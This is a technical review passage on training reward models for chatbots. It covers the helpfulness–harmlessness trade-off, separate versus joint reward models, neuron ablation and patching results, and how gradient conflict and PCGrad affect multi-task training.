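Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) cite Anthropic's work on the trade-off in *LLAMA 2* as the reason Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots. They collected about 1.4 million comparisons under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

Neither model was a specialist, however. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness data, together with samples of its safety data and of public datasets. The safety model's mix was 90% safety and harmlessness data and 10% helpfulness data. This is how often each ranked held-out pairs correctly:

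| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |

Each model did best on its own domain, but both stayed above chance on the other, unlike Anthropic's pure specialists. The helpfulness model, which had the more varied training mix, was only 1.7 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety pairs. The gap was larger on pairs where annotators had called one answer "significantly better", with the helpfulness model wrong 10.1% of the time and the safety model 5.7%. Touvron and colleagues consider these pairs the most important for improving the chatbot.

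The small share of helpfulness data also improved the safety model. Touvron and colleagues found it especially useful on pairs in which both answers were safe, which made up 47% of the safety dataset. In another 35% both answers were unsafe, and only 18% paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Most "safety" comparisons therefore depended on differences other than whether an answer was safe, and the model could plausibly learn some of these from helpfulness data.

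Touvron and colleagues' explanation for the table is close to Anthropic's hypothesis. They suggest that a single model has a harder task than two separate ones because it must both choose the better answer and distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones. But they compare two data mixes, not specialists with a joint model trained on everything, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a single model would have lost. They saw no negative transfer from the public datasets and kept them in the mix.

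With a separate safety model, Touvron and colleagues could also add a loss term that used the annotators' labels of whether each answer was safe. The Bradley-Terry loss alone does not tie any particular score to unsafe answers. The added term raised accuracy on safety pairs only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe answers that scored below a fixed threshold from 73.0% to 90.4%.

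### Two labels for the same answers

Anthropic's workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in different conversations, so a model could satisfy both sets of labels by classifying the type of request. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked workers to rank the same two answers twice, once for each value. In one example, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, and the answer that complies is more helpful while the refusal is more harmless. If those two labels were pooled without marking which value each one measured, they would contradict each other, however well the model classified requests.

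Dai and colleagues therefore train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For a more harmful answer a and a less harmful answer b, its loss is

loss = −ln σ(C(a) − C(b)) − ln σ(s_a C(a)) − ln σ(s_b C(b))

where σ(z) = 1/[1 + exp(−z)], and s is +1 for an answer that workers marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, so that zero becomes the boundary between them.

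The boundary lets a developer set harmlessness as a limit. Training maximizes the chatbot's average reward while keeping its average cost below a threshold. A penalty weight on cost rises while the answers are too harmful and falls once they meet the limit. Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low fixed weights improved one value but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

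Separate questions also produced more consistent labels. Workers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. A reward model trained on the overall preference would thus have noisier labels, which could make it less accurate even without interference between domains during training.

A table in *Safe RLHF* lists a "unified" reward model with 73.95% accuracy beside three others with 75.73% to 78.13%. "Unified" here means that the model pools helpfulness data from all three training rounds. None of the four models combines helpfulness with harmlessness, and the test data differ, so the lower accuracy is not evidence of negative transfer between the two.

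Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, had annotators judge the same question-and-answer pairs both with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and with a single overall preference. They then trained three chatbots on each kind of label and compared them with the same chatbots before training.

| Chatbot | Helpfulness wins, one label | Helpfulness wins, two labels | Harmlessness wins, one label | Harmlessness wins, two labels |
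|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

The two-label chatbots did better in every comparison, but the number of labels wasn't the only difference. They were trained with a reward model, a cost model and the adjustable penalty, while the one-label chatbots were trained with a single reward model and ordinary reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. A cleaner test would hold the training algorithm fixed and change only the reward model.

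*BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset in which annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, reports no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label, so helpfulness isn't simply the opposite of safety. The two values could still conflict on harmful requests if they go together on other requests, since the opposing correlations could cancel out overall.

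### Do good judges of one value do badly on the other?

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for the trade-off in finished reward models. Their benchmark has more than 18,000 preference pairs, based on real users' prompts and covering 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios. They tested 19 models, including general chatbots acting as judges, and ranked the top ten separately on each value. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranked first on helpfulness but much lower on harmlessness.

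They give two explanations. One is the familiar conflict over harmful requests. The other is a difference in style. Helpfulness data tends to favour detailed answers and harmlessness data tends to favour refusals, so a reward model that relies on surface features could learn one preference at the expense of the other. They did not test this hypothesis. The benchmark does not treat every refusal as the best answer, because when two answers are equally harmless, the one that offers more guidance gets the higher mark. Some of the chatbot judges had safety rules that sometimes led them to give a neutral verdict on harmful material instead of choosing an answer.

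The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only ten models, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Picking the top ten also tends to create a negative correlation, because a model with a mediocre score on one value needs a high score on the other to qualify. Across all 19 models, the published helpfulness and harmlessness scores for picking the best of several answers correlate at about +0.78, so models that judge one value well usually judge the other well too.

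Neither correlation measures negative transfer, since the 19 models differ in size, training data and design. A low harmlessness score might mean that helpfulness data interfered, or that the developer used little harmlessness data.

### Whether scale still softens the trade-off

The reward-model evidence that size helps dates from 2022 (Anthropic) and 2023 (Zeng and colleagues). Nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's full range of mixes and sizes with current models. Tanwar and Atanasova found in 2026 that mixed models still did not consistently match specialists, so the problem hasn't disappeared.

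More recent studies mostly test chatbots rather than reward models. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) includes an experiment in which a safety classifier supplied the entire reward. Harmfulness fell in every model. Helpfulness fell by 34% in the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, but helpfulness on harmless prompts rose in all the larger ones. This fits the idea that small models are more likely to apply a safety standard where it doesn't belong, although a chatbot can also lose helpfulness because training damages its general abilities.

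Removing data from other domains doesn't necessarily make a chatbot safer either. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on a mix of safety and general reasoning problems. Leaving out the general problems noticeably reduced general ability and did not improve safety.

Many developers keep the two rewards separate. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. It assigned each general query to one of the two datasets, so the developers did the sorting that Anthropic thought a mixed model might do internally. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) likewise recommends a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones, instead of a single preference reward.

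Separate models can also differ in size. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model with 8 billion. Some developers also want a firmer limit on harm than a combined score can express. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished chatbot will stay within its cost limit, and keeps the separate cost model to provide that guarantee. This requires a separate score for harmlessness, even if a single model could judge both values equally well. However, one network with two scoring heads could supply both scores.

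## What joint training does inside a reward model

Accuracy can show that a joint model does worse than its specialists, but not what changed inside the network. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the change in individual neurons. They used six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and three of SmolLM2 (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters). From each, they trained a helpfulness specialist, a harmlessness specialist and a joint model on Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons. They repeated each training run with three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models in total.

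### How much the joint models lost

This table gives the joint model's accuracy minus the specialist's, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Anthropic's held-out pairs | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | −5.9 | −18.6 | −0.7 |
| SmolLM2 360M | −3.7 | −8.3 | −1.8 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-2 small | −4.3 | −13.2 | −1.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | −3.1 | −9.2 | +0.5 |
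| GPT-2 large | −4.4 | −11.6 | −1.8 |

On Anthropic's pairs, Tanwar and Atanasova report a single accuracy for the joint model across both domains. The first column compares that accuracy with the weaker of the two specialists, so the true average loss in accuracy is at least as large as the column shows. The other columns cover eight harmlessness tasks and 17 helpfulness tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

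The small models clearly show negative transfer, even on the kind of data they trained on. Within the SmolLM2 family, the loss on Anthropic's pairs shrinks from about six points in the smallest model to about one in the largest, so contradictory labels cannot explain most of the smallest model's loss. This comparison is cleaner than Zeng and colleagues', whose larger models came from a different family than their smaller ones. It also agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models lose less. GPT-2 shows no such trend, but its largest version varied the most between seeds and is less than half the size of the largest SmolLM2.

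On the benchmark tasks, nearly all the loss is in harmlessness. But in six of the eight harmlessness tasks, the correct choice is mostly the refusal, so a rule that always preferred the refusal would average about 70%, close to the harmlessness specialists' averages of 69% to 73%.

### Judgement or a fixed preference

XSTest shows whether a model does more than prefer refusals. It contains 154 prompts that a chatbot should refuse and 250 that sound alarming but are harmless, so the right answer depends on the prompt. These are the average accuracies over all the starting models:

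| Reward model | Should refuse | Should respond | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness specialist | 98.67% | 5.76% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness specialist | 11.51% | 91.36% | 51.4% |
| Joint model | 86.08% | 63.91% | 75.0% |

The joint model shows negative transfer on both halves of the test, scoring 12.6 and 27.5 points below the relevant specialist. Yet it is the only one of the three models that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt reasonably well. A rule that ignored the prompt and always preferred refusals would score 100% and 0%, for a mean of 50%, and the harmlessness specialist barely improves on that mean. The helpfulness specialist comes close to never preferring refusals.

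A strong bias could still hide some ability to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones, which a developer could recover by adding a constant to every refusal's score. If the gap between the refusal's score and the other answer's score is normally distributed, with the same spread for both kinds of prompt, the accuracies imply that the average gaps for dangerous and harmless prompts are 1.44 standard deviations apart in the joint model, 0.64 in the harmlessness specialist and 0.16 in the helpfulness specialist. Under that assumption, the joint model tells the prompts apart better than either specialist, so a better-placed threshold doesn't fully explain its advantage.

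The joint model's mean on XSTest also rises with model size, from 68% to 78% to 83% across the three SmolLM2 models, while the specialists stay close to 50% even at the largest size.

The joint models are much worse at some other refusals. On average they prefer the refusal for only 42% of RewardBench's dangerous requests, compared with 96% for the harmlessness specialists. For the joint SmolLM2 models, this figure rises with size from 15% to 36% to 69%, so the small joint models do fail to recognize many dangerous requests. But this test has no harmless requests that look dangerous, so the specialists' 96% may again reflect a fixed preference for refusing.

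### What low retention means

Behavioural retention, the joint model's accuracy on the items that at least one specialist gets right, averages 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks. It is high for refusals of offensive requests (0.87) and for AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following (0.81 to 0.96). It is low (0.24 to 0.26) on three of the four adversarial tests from LLMBar, in which the wrong answer looks helpful but doesn't do what the prompt asks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behaviour and degrades more specialized skills.

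Retention is a weak basis for that conclusion. When the specialists have opposite biases, one is usually right where the other is wrong, so at least one is right on most test items. Retention is then close to the joint model's ordinary accuracy, which averages 50.5% on helpfulness tasks and 61.0% on harmlessness tasks. To retain everything, the joint model would have to agree with one specialist on some items and the other specialist on the rest.

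The harmlessness specialist gets 64% to 74% of the adversarial tests right, which Tanwar and Atanasova read as robustness against deceptive answers. But on AlpacaEval's easy and hard sets, the same specialist picks the worse answer more than 80% of the time. A simpler explanation is that it gives low scores to answers that look helpful, whether or not they are good. A joint model without this bias scores low on retention even though it hasn't lost a skill.

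All three kinds of model score between 22% and 27% on precise instruction following. Guessing among four answers gives 25%, so there was hardly any skill to retain. Two specialists that differ only in their random seed would also disagree on some items, so computing retention between such pairs would show how much of the shortfall in retention is ordinary training noise.

### Finding the neurons

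A neuron here is one of the thousands of intermediate values that each layer computes, and its activation is the size of that value for a given input. Tanwar and Atanasova ran the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness conversations, averaged each neuron's activation and kept the 10% of neurons with the highest averages. They did the same with the harmlessness specialist on harmlessness conversations.

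The two sets overlap by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets that match their neuron counts in each layer overlap by 30%. Random sets drawn evenly from all layers would overlap by only about 5%, so most of the chance overlap arises because highly active neurons cluster in the late layers.

The remaining 20 points could also arise because both specialists began as copies of the same language model, and the random sets do not rule this out. A neuron that was highly active on almost any conversation in the original model will probably stay highly active in both copies, even if it has nothing to do with either value. Comparing the sets with the original model's most active neurons would test this.

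High activation also doesn't mean that a neuron influences which answer the model prefers. A neuron that adds the same amount to both answers' scores has no effect on the ranking. Tanwar and Atanasova found that activations differed very little between preferred and rejected answers, with a root mean square difference of 0.001 to 0.005. They also found that removing the neurons whose activations had changed most from the original model did less damage than removing the most active ones. The highly active neurons therefore matter to the score, but perhaps because any score depends on them.

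### Removing neurons

To remove a neuron, or ablate it, Tanwar and Atanasova set its activation to zero while the model processes a prompt and answer. They did this in the joint model for three groups of neurons and recorded the change in average accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| In both specialists' sets | −10.0 | −4.4 |
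| In the harmlessness set only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| In the helpfulness set only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, but the comparison favours them. If each specialist's set contains 10% of the neurons and the overlap is 50% of their union, then 6.7% are shared and 3.3% are unique to each specialist, although Tanwar and Atanasova report that the shared group is under 5%. Setting a neuron to zero also disturbs the network more when its usual activation is high, and shared neurons had to rank among the most active for both specialists.

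The results on individual tasks look like general damage to the scoring. Removing the shared neurons moved accuracy towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, on 16 of the 17 RewardBench tasks. For example, accuracy fell from 94% to 73% on the hard AlpacaEval set and rose from 21% to 36% on LLMBar's manually written adversarial items.

The same pattern appears in the specialists. After Tanwar and Atanasova removed the harmlessness specialist's own top neurons, its accuracy on XSTest fell from 99% to 71% on prompts it should refuse and rose from 6% to 33% on prompts it should answer. They infer that these neurons suppress the opposing value, but a weaker preference for refusals would produce the same numbers.

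A loss in both domains shows that both rely on the shared neurons, which would be true whether the domains cooperated or competed there.

### Patching one model's activations into another

Activation patching can separate those two possibilities better. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a specialist on a prompt and answer, and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the joint model on the same text, replacing its activations in those neurons with the saved ones.
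3. Record how the joint model's accuracy on each task changes.
4. Repeat with the other specialist and compare the direction of the two changes.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares a language model before and after preference training with a similar method, swapping one whole layer at a time. Tanwar and Atanasova give a task +1 if both specialists' activations move accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they move it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither has an effect. They reason that neurons encoding features useful to both values should score above zero, and that neurons encoding incompatible features should score below zero.

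| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, as a control for shared | +0.375 | +0.088 |
| Unique to one specialist | +0.375 | +0.029 |
| Random, as a control for unique | 0.000 | +0.019 |

The published values suggest that each task's score is an average over the six starting models. If so, the specialists pushed in opposite directions in about three quarters of the harmlessness cases. The large contrast with the control is the study's best evidence that the specialists use the shared neurons differently. On helpfulness tasks, the specialists pushed in the same direction about as often as in opposite ones, so there is almost no sign of conflict. The score counts a tiny change in accuracy as much as a large one.

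The harmlessness result still doesn't show that the shared neurons cause negative transfer. If one specialist always rewards compliance and the other always rewards refusal, as in the toy formula for Anthropic's hypothesis, patching in their activations would shift the joint model's scores in opposite directions even if the joint model had combined the two standards perfectly.

Patching can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the method's main risks, along with replacing several correlated variables at once. The risk is greater when the activations come from a separately trained network, as they do here.

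The largest SmolLM2 had the least negative transfer, even though removing its joint model's top neurons lowered performance on harmlessness tasks by 27.6 points, compared with 9.5 for the smallest. This is the opposite of what might be expected if competition for neurons caused the loss, since models that depend more on their highly active neurons would then lose more. A direct test would give each value its own neurons during training and see whether the loss disappears. Tanwar and Atanasova propose disentangling the shared neurons as future work.

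### Sharing neurons without interference

Two values can share every neuron and still not interfere. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a = u + v and b = u − v, where u measures how helpful an answer is and v how harmless. The next layer can recover both exactly:

u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2

The overlap is 100%, but neither signal distorts the other. Setting either neuron to zero would corrupt both signals. A helpfulness specialist that never learned v would have a = b = u, so patching in its activations would keep u and erase v. Patching from the harmlessness specialist would do the reverse. This network would therefore produce much of the same neuron evidence even though its signals don't interfere with each other.

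The effect of joint training depends on whether the values use separate directions, meaning different combinations of neurons. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) looks for such directions by subtracting the rejected answer's hidden state from the preferred one's and finding the main patterns in these differences. Each pattern becomes a separate reward, and a weighted sum of them can represent a particular person's or group's preferences. However, the method always produces perpendicular directions, so this result is not evidence that human values are independent.

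### Evidence from larger models

The closest precedent for the neuron results comes from chatbots. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained separate versions on harmlessness and helpfulness preferences and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. The harmlessness and helpfulness rankings were strongly correlated, while the rankings for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar to them.

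They then patched the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from one version into the other. In Llama 2, activations from the helpfulness version raised the safety version's helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harm score by 9.7. Patching in the other direction lowered the helpfulness version's harm score by 12.9 and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same trade-off.

These swaps are easier to interpret than those between fully retrained reward models, because Chen and colleagues trained only multipliers on the neurons' activations and left the original weights unchanged. That choice also limited both values to the same kind of adjustment, which may have increased the overlap. The study compares separately trained versions and includes no jointly trained model, so it doesn't measure negative transfer either.

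For reward models of a more typical size, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two with 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward outputs a single score, while ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt. The final score is a weighted sum of the last hidden state, which is itself a sum of what each layer adds. With w as the weights, the score therefore splits exactly into contributions:

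r = b + w·e + Σ (w·attention output + w·MLP output), summed over the layers

Here b is a constant, e is the initial representation of the text, and attention and MLP are the two parts of each layer. In Skywork-Reward, the ten parts that contributed most to the score overlapped by 82% to 100% between helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In ArmoRM the overlap was 43% to 67%, so a model with separate objectives seems to use more separate parts. These parts are coarse, though, and some contribute heavily to almost every score. For example, the last MLP was among the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

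Nadaf also found that the size of a part's contribution poorly predicted its causal importance. In a helpfulness pair scored by Skywork-Reward, the last MLP contributed the most, but patching the first MLP changed the score far more. Across all 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf tested only one pair per value, so these correlations are rough.

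The directions for the four qualities all pointed broadly the same way. Their cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. Some agreement is expected, since each direction separates better answers from worse ones and the model gives better answers higher scores. Still, qualities can evidently share a lot inside a model without having opposed representations.

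Other work suggests that training data can change one value without changing another. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-oriented pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the same tool into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a few features.

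Shi and colleagues selected features that respond differently to preferred and rejected answers, rather than ranking features by average activation. They kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety and used them to find the preference pairs with the strongest safety signal. Reversing the labels on 5% of the pairs, chosen by that signal, cut the larger model's safety accuracy from 94.9% to 75.1% after retraining, while chat accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.5%. When they chose pairs by the size of the reward gap instead, safety accuracy fell to 81.1% and chat accuracy to 54.5%. Removing the 4% of pairs with the weakest safety signal raised safety accuracy to 96.5%, with chat accuracy at 90.9%.

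Safety and chat quality are therefore at least partly separable in these models. But the training pairs were mostly about safety, so much of the chat ability probably came from the original language model. A reward model that has to learn both values from preference data might separate them less well.

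## Gradient conflict and whether it predicts harm

Two values can share neurons without interfering, so overlap inside a reward model does not explain negative transfer. Many researchers look instead at gradient conflict, which occurs when a training step that improves the model on one domain, such as code, makes it worse on another, such as safety. At least at that step, the two domains require different changes to the same parameters. Su and colleagues are among those who appeal to gradient conflict in work on reward models. Conflict slows training, but it is much less clear whether it also makes the finished model worse at judging responses.

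### What one joint step does to each domain

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on domains A and B, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A step on domain B's data alone changes A's loss by about

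−η g_A·g_B

The dot stands for the inner product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the inner product is negative, the step for B raises A's loss, and the gradients conflict.

A joint step follows the sum of the two gradients, so

change in A's loss ≈ −η g_A·(g_A + g_B) = −η(‖g_A‖² + g_A·g_B)

where ‖g_A‖ is the length of g_A. The joint step includes A's own gradient, which always lowers A's loss, so conflict has to outweigh that before A gets worse. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). A's loss rises only if

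cosine < −‖g_A‖ / ‖g_B‖

If the gradients g_A and g_B are equally long, the joint step lowers both losses at any cosine above −1. Domain A makes 1 + cosine times as much progress as it would from its own gradient alone, which is 40% as much at a cosine of −0.6. If g_B is three times as long as g_A, however, any cosine below −1/3 makes A worse.

Strong conflict late in training can be a sign that training has finished. At a minimum of the joint loss, the two gradients add up to zero, so unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions. Their cosine is then −1, even if the joint model is more accurate on new pairs than either specialist.

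All of this holds only for small steps. The effect of a longer one also depends on how the loss curves.

### The gradient of a preference pair

For a reward model with fixed features, the Bradley-Terry loss shows exactly when two preference pairs conflict. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, r = w·φ, where φ lists the features and w their weights. Let d be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The score gap is then w·d, and the loss for the pair is

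loss = ln[1 + exp(−w·d)]

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is −exp(−w·d) / [1 + exp(−w·d)]. With σ(z) = 1/[1 + exp(−z)], that equals −σ(−w·d). The gap changes with w at the rate d, so

gradient = −σ(−w·d) d

The factor σ(−w·d) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. For a second pair with feature difference d′, the inner product of the two gradients is

σ(−w·d) σ(−w·d′) (d·d′)

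Both probabilities are positive, so two pairs conflict exactly when d·d′ is negative. Training changes how strong the conflict is but never its sign.

The probabilities also determine how much each pair contributes to the gradient. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 3 has a factor of 0.047, while one that it ranks wrongly by the same gap has a factor of 0.953, about 20 times as large. A domain that the model has already learned therefore has small gradients, and the larger gradients of a badly learned domain can dominate the updates for a while. As the model gets worse at the first domain, that domain's gradients grow again and counteract the other's. Each domain's gradient averages over many pairs, so changes in these factors can make conflict between domains appear or disappear during training, even though no two individual pairs switch between agreeing and conflicting.

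The same formula holds for a neural network if we replace d with the gradient of the preferred answer's score minus the gradient of the rejected answer's score. These gradients change as the network learns its features, so two pairs that conflict at the start may stop conflicting once the network represents them differently.

### Conflicting pairs that one model can satisfy

A reward model might have two features, accuracy and compliance. In a pair from the helpfulness data, the preferred answer is more accurate by 1 and more compliant by 2, so the feature difference is d = (1, 2). In a pair from the harmlessness data, the preferred answer is also more accurate by 1 but less compliant by 2, so d′ = (1, −2). The inner product of d and d′ is 1 − 4 = −3 and each has length √5, so the cosine between them is −3/5 = −0.6.

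Training starts from w = (0, 0), where the model gives each answer a probability of one half. The helpfulness specialist moves along (1, 2) and the harmlessness specialist along (1, −2). The joint step is half of d plus half of d′, which is (1, 0), times the learning rate. These are the score gaps that result, with a positive gap meaning the right order:

| Model | Weights | Gap on the helpfulness pair | Gap on the harmlessness pair |
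|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | (1, 2) | 5 | −3 |
| Harmlessness specialist | (1, −2) | −3 | 5 |
| Joint model | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Each specialist gets the other's pair wrong, but the joint model gets both right from its first training step onwards. The two pairs' gradients cancel on compliance, where they conflict, and leave only accuracy, where they agree. More training lengthens w without changing its direction, so both losses keep falling towards zero.

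The joint model still has drawbacks, because its gaps are smaller and it has stopped using a feature that is informative within each domain. Suppose a new helpfulness pair has d = (−0.5, 2), because the preferred answer is slightly less accurate but much more compliant. The specialist gives it a gap of 3.5, while the joint model gives it a gap of −0.5 and so prefers the wrong answer. The joint model shows negative transfer on this pair even though it fits all its training pairs.

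Better features remove both the conflict and the mistake. If the features distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the model can count compliance separately for each kind. The two differences become (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, −2), with an inner product of +1. The joint step now points along (2, 2, −2), or (1, 1, −1), which gives the new helpfulness pair a gap of 1.5. In this example, the conflict arises because the original features don't separate the two kinds of request. Bai and colleagues thought larger preference models might be able to separate them.

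If instead d′ = −d, as with contradictory labels, the two gaps are w·d and −w·d, so no w can make both positive. At w = (0, 0) the gradients cancel, so the joint model's weights do not change.

Between those cases, the cosine does not reliably predict whether a solution exists. For example, three pairs can have feature differences of equal length that point 120 degrees apart in a plane. The cosine between any two is −0.5, less negative than the −0.6 above, and any two of the pairs can be ranked correctly together. But the three vectors add up to zero, so the three gaps also add up to zero for every w, and at least one pair must be wrong or tied.

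### PCGrad

Several training methods try to remove conflict from each step. One of the best known is PCGrad, also called gradient surgery. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, explain the idea behind it: joint training slows down badly when gradients conflict, differ greatly in length and meet a joint loss that curves sharply along the step. PCGrad deals with the conflict. When the inner product is negative, it subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other:

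g_A′ = g_A − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B
g_B′ = g_B − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_A‖²) g_A

The step then follows g_A′ + g_B′. If the inner product is zero or positive, PCGrad leaves the gradients alone.

In the two-feature example, the specialists' first steps are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), times the learning rate. PCGrad changes them to (0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.4), which add up to (1.6, 0) instead of (1, 0). It therefore only lengthens the combined step, as raising the learning rate by 60% would. Many developers train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so even that difference would mostly disappear.

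When the gradients have different lengths, PCGrad also changes the direction. Collecting terms shows how:

g_A′ + g_B′ = (1 − g_A·g_B / ‖g_A‖²) g_A + (1 − g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

With two domains, PCGrad takes a weighted sum of the two gradients, with weights that change from step to step, and the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. At a cosine of −0.6 with g_B three times as long as g_A, the weights are 2.8 for g_A and 1.2 for g_B. The PCGrad step lowers A's loss, which the plain sum would have raised.

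PCGrad cannot help with contradictory labels. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, its subtraction step reduces both to zero, and the score gap stays at its initial value. Simply summing the gradients would at least move the gap to a compromise between the labels.

### Conflict and accuracy in other kinds of network

Mueller and colleagues tested whether gradient conflict predicts how well a network does on new data. They used GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and sets of image tasks that ranged from recognizing clothing and animals to labelling street scenes and celebrity photographs. Each task had its own output layer on top of a shared network. They searched for good training settings and repeated every run with three random seeds.

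One experiment used a dataset of clothing images split into two halves of 25,000. The first half was the task of interest, and the second was a partner task with either correct or randomly shuffled labels. Training with the correctly labeled partner improved test accuracy on the first half, and training with the shuffled partner reduced it. Both effects appeared early, when the training loss was still over a thousand times higher than its final value. At the same training loss, the network trained with the correctly labeled partner had higher test accuracy than the network trained alone, and the one trained with the shuffled partner had lower. So the shuffled labels did not reduce accuracy by preventing the network from fitting its training data.

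They then looked for an explanation of the difference in the training process, including sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the solution. Training with either partner produced solutions at least as flat as training alone, although researchers often associate flatter solutions with better results on new data. In CIFAR-100, a set of 20 small image tasks, joint training made the solutions sharper whether it helped or not. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points for fruit and vegetables and rose by 3.5 points for fish.

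Mueller and colleagues tested conflict directly on only three of the CIFAR-100 tasks. They trained each one with different random sets of partners, from two tasks in total up to all 20, and measured the cosine between the task's own gradient and the joint gradient. Lower cosines went with sharper solutions and noisier gradients, so conflict did make training worse by the usual measures. But conflict had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For the fish task, the set of partners with the lowest cosine gave the highest accuracy.

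This is good evidence that conflict need not cause harm, but the measure has a weakness. The joint gradient includes the task's own gradient, whose share shrinks as partners are added. If all the gradients were equally long and at right angles, so that none conflicted, the cosine between a task's gradient and the joint gradient would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with 20. A low value can therefore mean many partners rather than conflicting ones, and many partners also bring more images to learn from. Comparing partner sets of the same size would separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the number of partners. Mueller and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Royer and colleagues, in which conflict at the start of training correlated partly with transfer and conflict at the end did not. The late result makes sense because opposed gradients are normal near a joint minimum.

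### Plain sums of losses against special optimizers

If gradient conflict caused most negative transfer, methods that remove it should produce better models. Kurin and colleagues, one of two groups to test this in 2022, compared PCGrad and similar methods with adding up the losses, in image recognition and in reinforcement learning. On a task that asks a network to read two overlapping digits, ten runs of each method gave overlapping results, and the plain sum was among the fastest to train. Across all their experiments, no special method consistently beat the plain sum once the plain sum had ordinary safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping early or randomly switching off neurons during training. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which would explain why they did better in earlier comparisons where the plain sum had no safeguards.

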